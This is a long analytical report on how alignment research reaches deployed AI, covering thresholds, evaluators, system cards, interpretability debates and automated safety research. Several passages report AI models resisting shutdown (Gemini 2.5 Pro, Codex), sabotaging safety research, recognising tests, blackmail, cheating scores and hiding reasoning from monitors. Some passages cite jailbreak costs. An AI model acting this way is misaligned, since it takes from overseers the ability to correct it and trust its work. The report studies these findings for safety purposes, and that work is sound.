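### Capability thresholds from METR to state law

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add protection or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces policies based on such thresholds to an idea METR introduced in 2023. A company first tried one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later.

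By December 2025, nine of the twelve published policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's policy also covers misalignment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made much of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

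Thresholds went from a non-profit's proposal to state law in under three years, and several companies have kept them through many releases, which counts as level 4 by the policy route. Research probably made more difference to adoption here than it did for most training methods, because companies have little commercial reason to adopt a rule that can delay a product. Without the research, they might still have adopted a rule of this kind under political pressure, though perhaps a different one.

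SB 53 refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so a company can set its own thresholds and choose the tests for them. A threshold also becomes hard to apply when models become too capable for the tests to measure, as Anthropic's reliance on 16 survey responses illustrates.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often had little time and limited rights to publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in spring 2026, Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so or redact anything. Arrangements made later that year give some evaluators more independence.

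METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. The pilot addressed part of the problem METR had raised about GPT-5, because it assessed models in use inside the companies without having to wait for a release.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

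OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay matters most when the finding concerns a model about to be released. OpenAI can also influence which questions an evaluator asks through the agreed scope.

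Practical changes can follow outside scrutiny. For example, OpenAI widened the monitoring of its internal AI agents after an outside review in 2026.

### How far to trust a system card

System cards are the main public record of this testing, and companies write them about their own products. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula objects that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results because those results depend on private tests, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use.

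UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's second complaint is that Anthropic reported this in the card beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar practices across the industry and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google in some areas.

One reasonable defence of private tests is that publishing them can spoil them. In one hacking test, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw in a browser component and asked it to write an attack. Astra failed, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI believes this kind of recall may have inflated the score. The best compromise is probably to let trusted outsiders run private tests and publish their findings. Simula could criticise the Mythos 5 result only because Anthropic had disclosed it, so a company that published nothing would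 have escaped the criticism.

Some companies published almost nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic's card for two models ran to 122 pages and OpenAI's to about 32. xAI had no relevant card for Grok 3, and DeepSeek's technical report on R1 did not cover safety evaluations. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported tests for scheming or misalignment, so if alignment research influenced testing at other companies, there would be almost no public evidence of it.

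The cards also change after publication. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability, and removed a "metric comparison plot" to reduce confusion. Two weeks later it corrected some health scores. It therefore helps to note the version when citing a card as evidence.

### The objection from safety engineering

Some developers and researchers want to combine test results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment have since adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that alignment researchers use the term but not much of the method.

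In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the moment of release, when a developer argues that the finished model is safe because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, which testing confirms but cannot replace.

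AI developers have to rely more heavily on tests than other engineers do because they know much less about how their product works. An engineer can calculate the load on a turbine blade, but nobody can yet derive a model's behaviour from its training data. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new and its testing rigorous, but argue that developers could still record and justify their choices about data, training and management.

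In its argument about Opus 4.6, Anthropic first claimed that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. METR agreed with the claim, although the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and Anthropic had to review those by hand.

METR's review also gives a good reason to start such reviews earlier. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

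## Counts of what is published and what is adopted

Human feedback, activation probes and scheming tests show that alignment research can reach deployed systems, but these examples don't show how often it does. Measuring that requires a count across many papers or products, including research that was never adopted. No published study appears to estimate the share of alignment papers that developers have adopted. Existing counts measure related things, such as what researchers write about, who cites them and which kinds of safeguard appear in products.

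### What researchers publish

The largest count, in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva mainly wanted to know whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found that no safety paper named these communities. The count could also serve as the denominator for an adoption rate.

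A language model read each title and abstract and picked out possible safety papers. A second pass, with a longer prompt, kept only the 2,182 papers in which safety was a main goal. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

To check the labels, Silva repeated both passes on samples with a different language model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first pass and 85% in the second. They would often agree by chance in the second, because 77% of papers passed it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first pass and 0.46 for the second. However, when the models disagreed in the second pass, a human reader agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

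Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (761), red-teaming (422, on attacking models to find their weaknesses), or alignment training (398). Only 14 were about scheming and deception, and 11 were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report tests in both areas in their system cards. Evaluators often publish on their own websites or in developers' documents, so a count of conference papers misses some of the research that developers have most clearly used.

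Silva also found that 0.8% of the safety papers, or about 17, drew evidence from deployed systems. This figure describes the researchers' data and doesn't measure adoption, because a company can use a method that its inventors tested only on a small model.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) chose papers by institution instead. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to the universities.

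Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers contained them. Both figures are probably too low. The medical terms listed are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper about diagnosing patients.

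They regard the companies' focus on pre-deployment work as a serious gap, because some harms appear only once people use a product. That concern is reasonable, but we can learn little about adoption from the finding. Human feedback and constitutional AI both count as pre-deployment work and reached millions of users. A study of how chatbots affect their users would count as post-deployment research even if no company changed anything in response.

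### What companies keep to themselves

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although developers commonly use filters. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Companies have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to describe the protection in detail, whereas attacks are publishable because they reveal weaknesses. The literature can therefore contain many attacks but few of the defences in use. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, where companies describe some of their filters.

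Selective publication causes a similar problem for estimates of how much of a developer's research concerns safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) counted 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, published by the end of 2025. A language model classified each one from its title alone. The share about safety seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which surprised Finke.

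The margins of error overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the data do not support a firm ranking. Readers who commented on Finke's count pointed out that it left out the many safety posts Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind's total includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers safety's share.

The more basic difficulty is that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company completes 30 safety projects and 70 capability projects, and publishes 20 of the safety projects and 5 of the capability projects. Safety is 30% of its research but 80% of its publications. If it publishes 15 capability projects the next year and changes nothing else, safety's share of publications drops to 57%. Anthropic's apparent decline could have happened this way, since by 2025 it had more products to write about.

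### Citations and access to models

A 2026 dataset of 521 safety papers and blog posts addresses whether researchers need the most capable models. The papers and posts date from 2019 to 2025 and come from three editions of an annual review of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of them by how much the central result depended on frontier models, and the other 44 had too little evidence to score.

| Score | What the central result needed | Share of the 477 |
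|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model | 12.4% |
| 2 | A smaller, older or specialised model | 52.0% |
| 3 | A weaker model would do, but better ones strengthened the work | 32.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model | 2.7% |

Needs varied by subject. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, while 62.5% of those on evaluation scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring models had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%.

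The scores are approximate. When a person labelled ten papers by hand, the model's score matched on five and was one level off on the others. None of these disagreements involved a score of 4, so they are little help in judging the accuracy of the 2.7% figure. In a separate test on 100 papers, the share scored 4 ranged from 0% to 5% across three versions of the instructions. Frontier dependence therefore seems rare in published work, though the dataset could not include unpublished research inside developers, where it is probably most common.

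This is good news for outside researchers, but a result that can be produced without a frontier model is not necessarily adopted. For example, probes that worked on short prompts failed on Gemini's long ones until Google's researchers redesigned the probes. Research that needs a frontier model can still be adopted. The paper on deliberative alignment scored 4, and OpenAI used the method in a product the same month the paper was published.

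Developers contributed to 36% of the work whose authors' affiliations were known, but to 52% of the most-cited quarter. About 30% of developers' contributions were highly cited, compared with about 16% of everyone else's. The difference could reflect better research, better models or a larger audience.

Most of these citations come from other researchers, who can cite a method that no company uses. Citations in patents and clinical guidelines are also imperfect evidence of use, but they come from documents closer to practice. Alignment research has nothing quite like them, although system cards could eventually serve a similar purpose.

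Citation totals can also depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and describes one of the most widely adopted methods in the field. Including it would have increased the total for OpenAI's generative AI papers in the sample by 73%, from 17,709 citations (adjusted for shared authorship).

Marius Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, examined whether researchers who cite interpretability work also build on it. They assembled a citation network of more than 185,000 papers around two series of language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023, surveyed 138 researchers and labelled 556 papers by hand. Researchers in other areas often cited interpretability papers, and many new methods drew heavily on interpretability findings. But the most influential papers in other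 areas tended to cite those findings without depending on them.

That study is now mainly of historical interest because it ends before developers disclosed their use of probes and steering. It also measured influence on other researchers rather than on products. Its hand-labelling is still a useful model, because a reader can tell whether a paper relied on a finding or only mentioned it, and citation counts don't show this difference.

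### Agent research compared with 21 products

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, came closer to measuring adoption because they examined products as well as papers. They studied agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running commands, editing files and browsing the web. As of April 2026, their sample contained 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons. They sorted the safeguards that involve a human into five categories.

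| Safeguard | How it works | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | A person sets which files, tools or networks the agent may use | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent pauses and asks the user to allow an action | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | A person writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Data or tools carry marks that restrict what the agent does with them | 8 | 0 |
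| Intent anchoring | The system checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on a coding scheme. One of them then coded the rest, and the other spot-checked the work.

Wang and colleagues' table covers 30 different papers, five of which appear in two categories. Of the 30, 19 (63%) concern at least one kind of safeguard that products use. Written policies were the most studied category, and two-thirds of the products had them. These counts support only a weaker version of the study's conclusion that academics neglect the safeguards that industry uses and favour ones that it does not.

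However, papers and products in the same category can still differ greatly. Most of the 13 papers on written policies proposed formal rules that a separate program enforces. Many products instead let users write instructions in ordinary language, which the agent reads and is supposed to follow. None of the papers examined such user-written rules. Four papers proposed rules that change while the agent works, but no product had them.

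Users who have to approve dozens of actions at runtime soon stop reading the requests. RTBAS requests approval only for actions that look risky, and in its developers' experiments it stopped every targeted attack with a 2% loss of usefulness. No product had adopted it, although OpenAI's Codex similarly requested approval only when an action would leave a protected environment.

Some of the popular safeguards also owe little to recent research. Firewalls and file permissions existed long before language models, so a company could give its agent scope limits without reading any of the four papers. The 16 products therefore shouldn't be counted as 16 adoptions of alignment research.

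The two zeros depend partly on how Wang and colleagues defined their categories. Salesforce's agent platform labels data internally, but Wang and colleagues did not count it because users cannot see the labels. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of how people take part in security, but the labels could well count as adoption in a study of what research reaches products.

Intent anchoring is even harder to count fairly. It works without any action by the user, and Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, so they could easily have missed it. Their tables do not include the "User Alignment Critic" that Google described in December 2025 for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. This separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, so it performs intent anchoring. Google said the design drew partly on CaMeL, one of the eight papers on trust labels. It is therefore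 safer to conclude that trust labels and intent anchoring were rare in products than that nobody used them.

The 13 papers on trust labels and intent anchoring were also new. The oldest dates from September 2024, which left companies at most 19 months to adopt any of them. Wang and colleagues see the zeros as a sign that companies have learned from experience to rely on people, but the zeros are early results and may not last.

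### A standard built from safeguards already in use

Another approach starts from defences that developers are known to use. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out the attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It based the standard entirely on defences that at least some developers already run in their products.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how four models performed against several hundred thousand automated prompts. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one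 would cost more than $14,000.

The costs apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled person might do better. But a difference this large suggests that a defence can be in production at one company while a competitor's model remains open to the attack it prevents. A count that treats a method as adopted once one developer uses it would not show this. Even within a company, using a method may not protect every model well. Google, for example, had reported using activation probes in Gemini six months before these results.

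FAR.AI did not trace the defences back to research papers, so its standard cannot give an adoption rate either. The standard would be a good starting point for tracing them, because it covers defences that several developers could use and does not depend on what any one developer chose to publish.

### How the rate changes with the denominator

About a dozen alignment methods have documented uses in released systems, including human feedback, activation probes and scheming tests. If each rests on roughly three papers, developers have adopted about 40 papers. If companies have disclosed only a third of the research they use, the number is about 120. The table shows both numbers as shares of the totals above.

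| Papers in the denominator | Total | Rate if 40 are in use | Rate if 120 are in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions selected from an annual review | 521 | 7.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety and reliability papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample | 1,178 | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Safety papers in Silva's sample | 2,182 | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Safety and ethics papers in Silva's sample | 6,408 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

These rates are illustrations, not estimates. A proper rate would count only adopted papers on the chosen list, and no list here contains all 40. A broader definition of alignment would also add some adopted papers, such as those on privacy. Still, the rate ranges from 0.6% to 23% even if everyone agrees on which methods work.

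More than half of Silva's safety papers (1,282 of 2,182) appeared in 2025 and have had little time to reach a product. If all 40 adopted papers appeared before 2025, excluding the 2025 papers would raise the adoption rate from 1.8% to 4.4%. No single waiting period suits every kind of research, because training methods published since 2022 reached products within months, while probes took about nine years.

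All of these rates weight each paper equally, as Project Hindsight did with its events. The InstructGPT paper counts the same as a paper that led to only one test of one model.

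## Which styles of alignment research are likely to reach systems

A single adoption rate combines research that a developer could use next month with research that nobody expects to use for years. Five styles of alignment research differ enough for a funder to consider them separately:

- Formal theory of agents uses mathematics to work out how an ideal decision-maker would reason and choose.
- Curiosity-driven experiments investigate something puzzling about a model, with no use chosen in advance.
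- Use-inspired basic research seeks understanding that would help with a practical problem, such as models that behave better when they recognise a test.
- Applied work inside developers improves the training and safeguards of the company's own models.
- Outside evaluation tests those models from another organisation.

A project can change style halfway through, and researchers inside developers work in several of these styles.

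### Four predictors of adoption

The historical studies suggest that four things help research get used: a committed user, shared staff or authorship, little sacrifice in using it, and enough time. As evidence for the first two, GAO ranked demand among the most important factors for DARPA's technologies, and medical discoveries with a company author moved to human trials about eight times faster. For alignment methods, little sacrifice means a low safety tax. In the table, T marks a judgement based on at least one traced AI case, and A marks one based on analogy or general argument.

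| Style | Committed user | Shared staff or authorship | Low cost of use | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theory of agents | Rarely (A) | Rarely (A) | Unclear (A) | Doubtful (A) |
| Curiosity-driven experiments | Seldom at first (A) | Sometimes (A) | Yes, for probes (T) | Doubtful: probes took nine years (T) |
| Use-inspired basic research | Often (T) | Often (T) | Yes, for probes and steering (T) | Probably: months to about five years (T) |
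| Applied work inside developers | Yes (T) | Yes (T) | Usually, since 2022 (T) | Yes: months (T) |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, at some developers (T) | Increasingly (T) | Yes (T) | Yes: months (T) |

Applied research done inside AI developers is the most likely to reach deployed systems, and formal theory is the least likely, though every judgement about formal theory rests on analogy. Evaluation work from outside the developers also scores well, partly because a test counts as adopted even if the developer ignores the result.

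Cost and commercial benefit mattered more than shared staff in two cases, but two are too few to establish a rule. Direct preference optimisation came from a university and no developer had committed to using it, but it reached a product in seven months because it made training simpler. Debate still has no known product use, although OpenAI researchers worked on it from the start.

### The dispute over practical interpretability

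Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had given up this aim and urged others to do the same. They want researchers to start with a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, choose a "proxy task" (a measurable version of the problem on today's models), and try the simplest methods first.

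The team still explores, but it aims to spend only about two weeks doing so before looking for a task that would confirm what it has found. If there is no such task, it usually moves on.

Its disappointing year with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. Another was that newer models show safety-relevant behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as recognising when they are being tested. The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the best way to suppress this awareness was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort the field had put into them. Nanda and colleagues still called ambitious work one bet among several, but argued that the next researcher would probably do more good on practical problems.

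Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected in a comment on the post that it is nearly impossible to identify a path to practical use in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. He expected that asking researchers for such a path, and for results within ten years, would steer them away from important science.

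Ngo then complained more broadly that a generation of safety researchers had settled for marginal gains. His examples included capability evaluations, safety cases and demonstrations meant to frighten politicians. He said this complaint was not mainly about Nanda's proposal, which he considered more principled than the work on his list.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal approaches, and that many people believe such approaches can substantially reduce risk. Another commenter agreed and expected major reductions in risk without anyone "solving" alignment.

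Ngo later regretted the word "marginalist" because it had mixed up two complaints, one about work that mainly produces political results and another about engineering that makes models behave better without explaining why. He wanted more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Formal theory of agents and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only fields that seemed reliably good to him. Shah kept his claim but pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

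Shah and Ngo still disagreed about whether engineering reduces risk on balance. Shah thinks the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so many modest improvements should help unless success or failure is already almost certain. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% but doubts that a broad set of such improvements would reliably add up to much.

Neither side offered a count. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often undirected curiosity leads nowhere. Shah's "vast majority" depends on how one weights advances, a problem that Project Hindsight never solved. Both sides could be partly right if most advances are marginal but a few large ones supply much of the value. The historical evidence is mixed. Bell Labs was looking for an electronic switch when it set up the group that invented the transistor, while the first linear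 probes were developed without a safety use in mind.

Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of AI progress, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside when it began scaling up deep learning to get better scores. He admitted that this answer was not fully satisfactory. The commenter's point is still a good reason not to assume that curiosity is harmless.

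### Whether practical metrics crowd out understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after Nanda's post, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding models. Gao compares practical methods to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Researchers who know why an alignment method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

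Gao believes ambitious work can be measured too. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in new models trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is not exact. Gao also concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

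*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Nanda by comparing interpretability to the Venetian glassworks of Murano during their 17th-century transformation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a middle position, crediting the practical side with grounding research in actual behaviour and data but arguing that both sides miss something.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger Yogesh makes a sharper criticism. Practical interpretability is supposed to help people understand a model and also improve a safety measure. Yogesh argues that reviewers judge a method that reads a model's internals by whether it beats a simple prompt, even though the method takes more resources. The research that survives is then whatever improved the safety measure, including methods that taught nobody anything about the model.

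Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool that writes descriptions of a model's activations. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of its description, and the description may include content that was never in the activation. But Anthropic checked the findings with other methods, which weakens the example, because a tool that is sometimes wrong can still be useful for suggesting where to look.

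Nanda and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism. They allow proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. In one experiment they praise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to find it. Tasks like these reward understanding directly, so researchers can avoid the trap, but only if funders and reviewers accept success on them as a result.

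The balance of the field has also changed since the dispute. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team spent 2026 moving from its long-term programme of full understanding to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. Nanda's advice was about what the next researcher should do, so it becomes less persuasive as large teams follow it. The case for funding ambitious interpretability is therefore stronger in late 2026 than it was a year earlier.

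### Research that developers would have done anyway

Developers tend to adopt research that saves them money or pleases their customers, and they have good reason to do such research themselves. If they would do it anyway, a grant for easily adopted work may change very little, and additional work may matter most in the areas developers adopt least.

A result with a small chance of adoption could bring about as much earlier use, on average, as one with a large chance, if nobody else would have found it soon. Suppose a cheaper training method has an 80% chance of adoption, but the developer would have invented it six months later anyway. On average, the research then brings 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 years of earlier use. Suppose a theoretical result has only a 5% chance of adoption, but nobody else would have found it for ten years. Its average is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 years, about the same as the training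 method's, although the training method is 16 times as likely to reach a product. A full comparison would also multiply each figure by how much safety a year of use provides.

The traced training methods fit the first half of the argument. Every one that reached a product had at least a moderate commercial reason behind it, and two teams published inoculation prompting in the same month. But developers have also adopted research with little commercial value, such as capability thresholds, which can delay a product, and tests for scheming, which can embarrass the company that publishes them. So research can be adopted and still make a difference.

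The second half of the argument is weaker. Developers may ignore a method because it protects against a danger that customers cannot see, or because it does not work. As with the medical discoveries that never reached a trial, nobody can tell which neglected methods should have been adopted. Low adoption is not evidence that a method is important, and a funder would need a separate reason to think it works.

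Supporters of applied research can also reply that earlier adoption matters, because a developer can release several models in six months. The quality of what is adopted matters too, because commercial pressure may produce a fix that works poorly. For example, Anthropic's first remedy for blackmail worked much less well outside the test than the one that replaced it about two months later. Customers would notice blackmail, but they could easily miss the difference between these two remedies until something went wrong.

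Nanda and colleagues look for problems that ordinary training or better data will not solve, and where their own skills help. Models' awareness of being tested qualified because realistic tests are hard to build. One reason is that a model can recognise text that another model wrote. This rule favours research that developers want but cannot easily produce by ordinary means. An outside grant probably has the best chance of making a difference there, and of funding work that gets used.

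### Research that may arrive too late

The median lag for famous medical treatments was 24 years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects alignment research to have much less time. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If research on the most dangerous systems has to be ready by then, work that takes as long as those medical treatments did will arrive too late.

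The lag between research and deployment has been far shorter in AI than in medicine, ranging from months for recent training methods and tests to about five years for human feedback. Software costs little to copy, and alignment methods don't need clinical trials.

However, these figures understate how long AI research takes to reach deployment. A method published in December 2022 can have shown a lag of at most four years by December 2026, so the list includes the quick methods from that time but omits any that need six years. Older methods give a better idea of the range. Probes took nine years to reach deployed systems, and debate has no known use after more than seven. The lags also exclude the years of work before the first paper.

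Short timelines therefore favour applied work and evaluation, but they don't rule out slower research. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that results arriving after 2028 will come too late. A project with a nine-year lag then keeps 40% of its expected value, so its results would need to be two and a half times as valuable as those of an otherwise equal project that will finish in time. Some theoretical work might meet that standard. Nanda and colleagues use similar reasoning when they give extra weight to futures in which AGI arrives within two to five years, because they most want to influence those futures. They would also keep their short feedback loops if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

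### Alignment research done by AI

AI systems may do much of the remaining research themselves. Anthropic has published two experiments on this. The first, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concerned a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success as follows:

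performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model could reach. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap gives a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% gives 79.4%.

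The best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The method got no further than level 2. Anthropic tested only one idea in this way and thinks the result may be partly due to a simple scoring method, but it warns that automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

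In the second experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to find methods for reducing ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the copies had never seen, and most of the gains held on larger models.

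The experiment also included 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in safety research, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general capability and scored above zero, which is not very surprising for untested proposals.

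The automated methods may also carry a higher safety tax than the headline result suggests. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and a developer would not ignore losses that large. The methods still passed the capability check because it had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The most relevant result for deployed systems came from a separate trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because it is the best of many attempts on the same kind of audit. Even so, AI systems working as researchers can now do a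 substantial part of ordinary post-training when someone supplies a good measure of success.

This makes human work on well-measured failures less valuable at the margin, but it makes evaluation more valuable, because an automated researcher has nothing to improve if nobody has built a test for the failure. Anthropic suggests that judging results, rather than having ideas, could become the main bottleneck. Shah, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, compares using AI researchers to hiring people, with the risk of hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. On tasks with a clear measure, Chen and colleagues' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly models rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

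### Theory written for AI readers

Automation might also benefit formal theory and ambitious interpretability. A commenter on Gao's post argued that a research agenda is promising if it could produce results given ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. Work done now would prepare for that labour, even if it looks very limited today.

The August experiment gives this idea some support, because the AI researchers relied heavily on published work. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and 95% of those for power-seeking used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. In a test on flattery, removing the initial literature review lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. An AI system can read thousands of papers without knowing their authors, so shared staff and a committed user may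 matter less for research that AI uses.

But the papers these AI systems used contained methods they could run and score within an hour, which a theorem about ideal agents does not provide. Starting the systems from a human expert's idea also did not improve their results. An AI that could apply a difficult theory might also be able to produce it, in which case ten years of human work would save it only a few weeks.

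There is a stronger case for theory that helps people check research done by AI systems than for formal theory of agents in general, because only the former has a use within a few years. Debate is one example, since it is meant for questions whose answers people cannot judge directly. If AI systems soon do most alignment research, those questions will become common, and someone will have to decide how to judge the answers before handing over the work.

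### Access to model internals

Researchers outside a developer usually cannot read its models' activations or change its training. This limits some styles of research more than others. Formal theorists need no access, and evaluators can do a lot through the same interface as customers. Interpretability researchers have to use open-weight models and hope that their results also hold for the developer's models.

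Even researchers at one frontier developer have only an outsider's access to other developers' models. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, found confusion about which instruction took priority, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown did. Gemini then always complied. Palisade, an outside research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown, but Nanda's team could not really investigate why because those models were closed.

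The Gemini case also shows how much researchers can learn from written reasoning alone, though they may learn less from it in future models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. As models write down less of what they compute, outsiders without access to activations will fall further behind researchers who have it.

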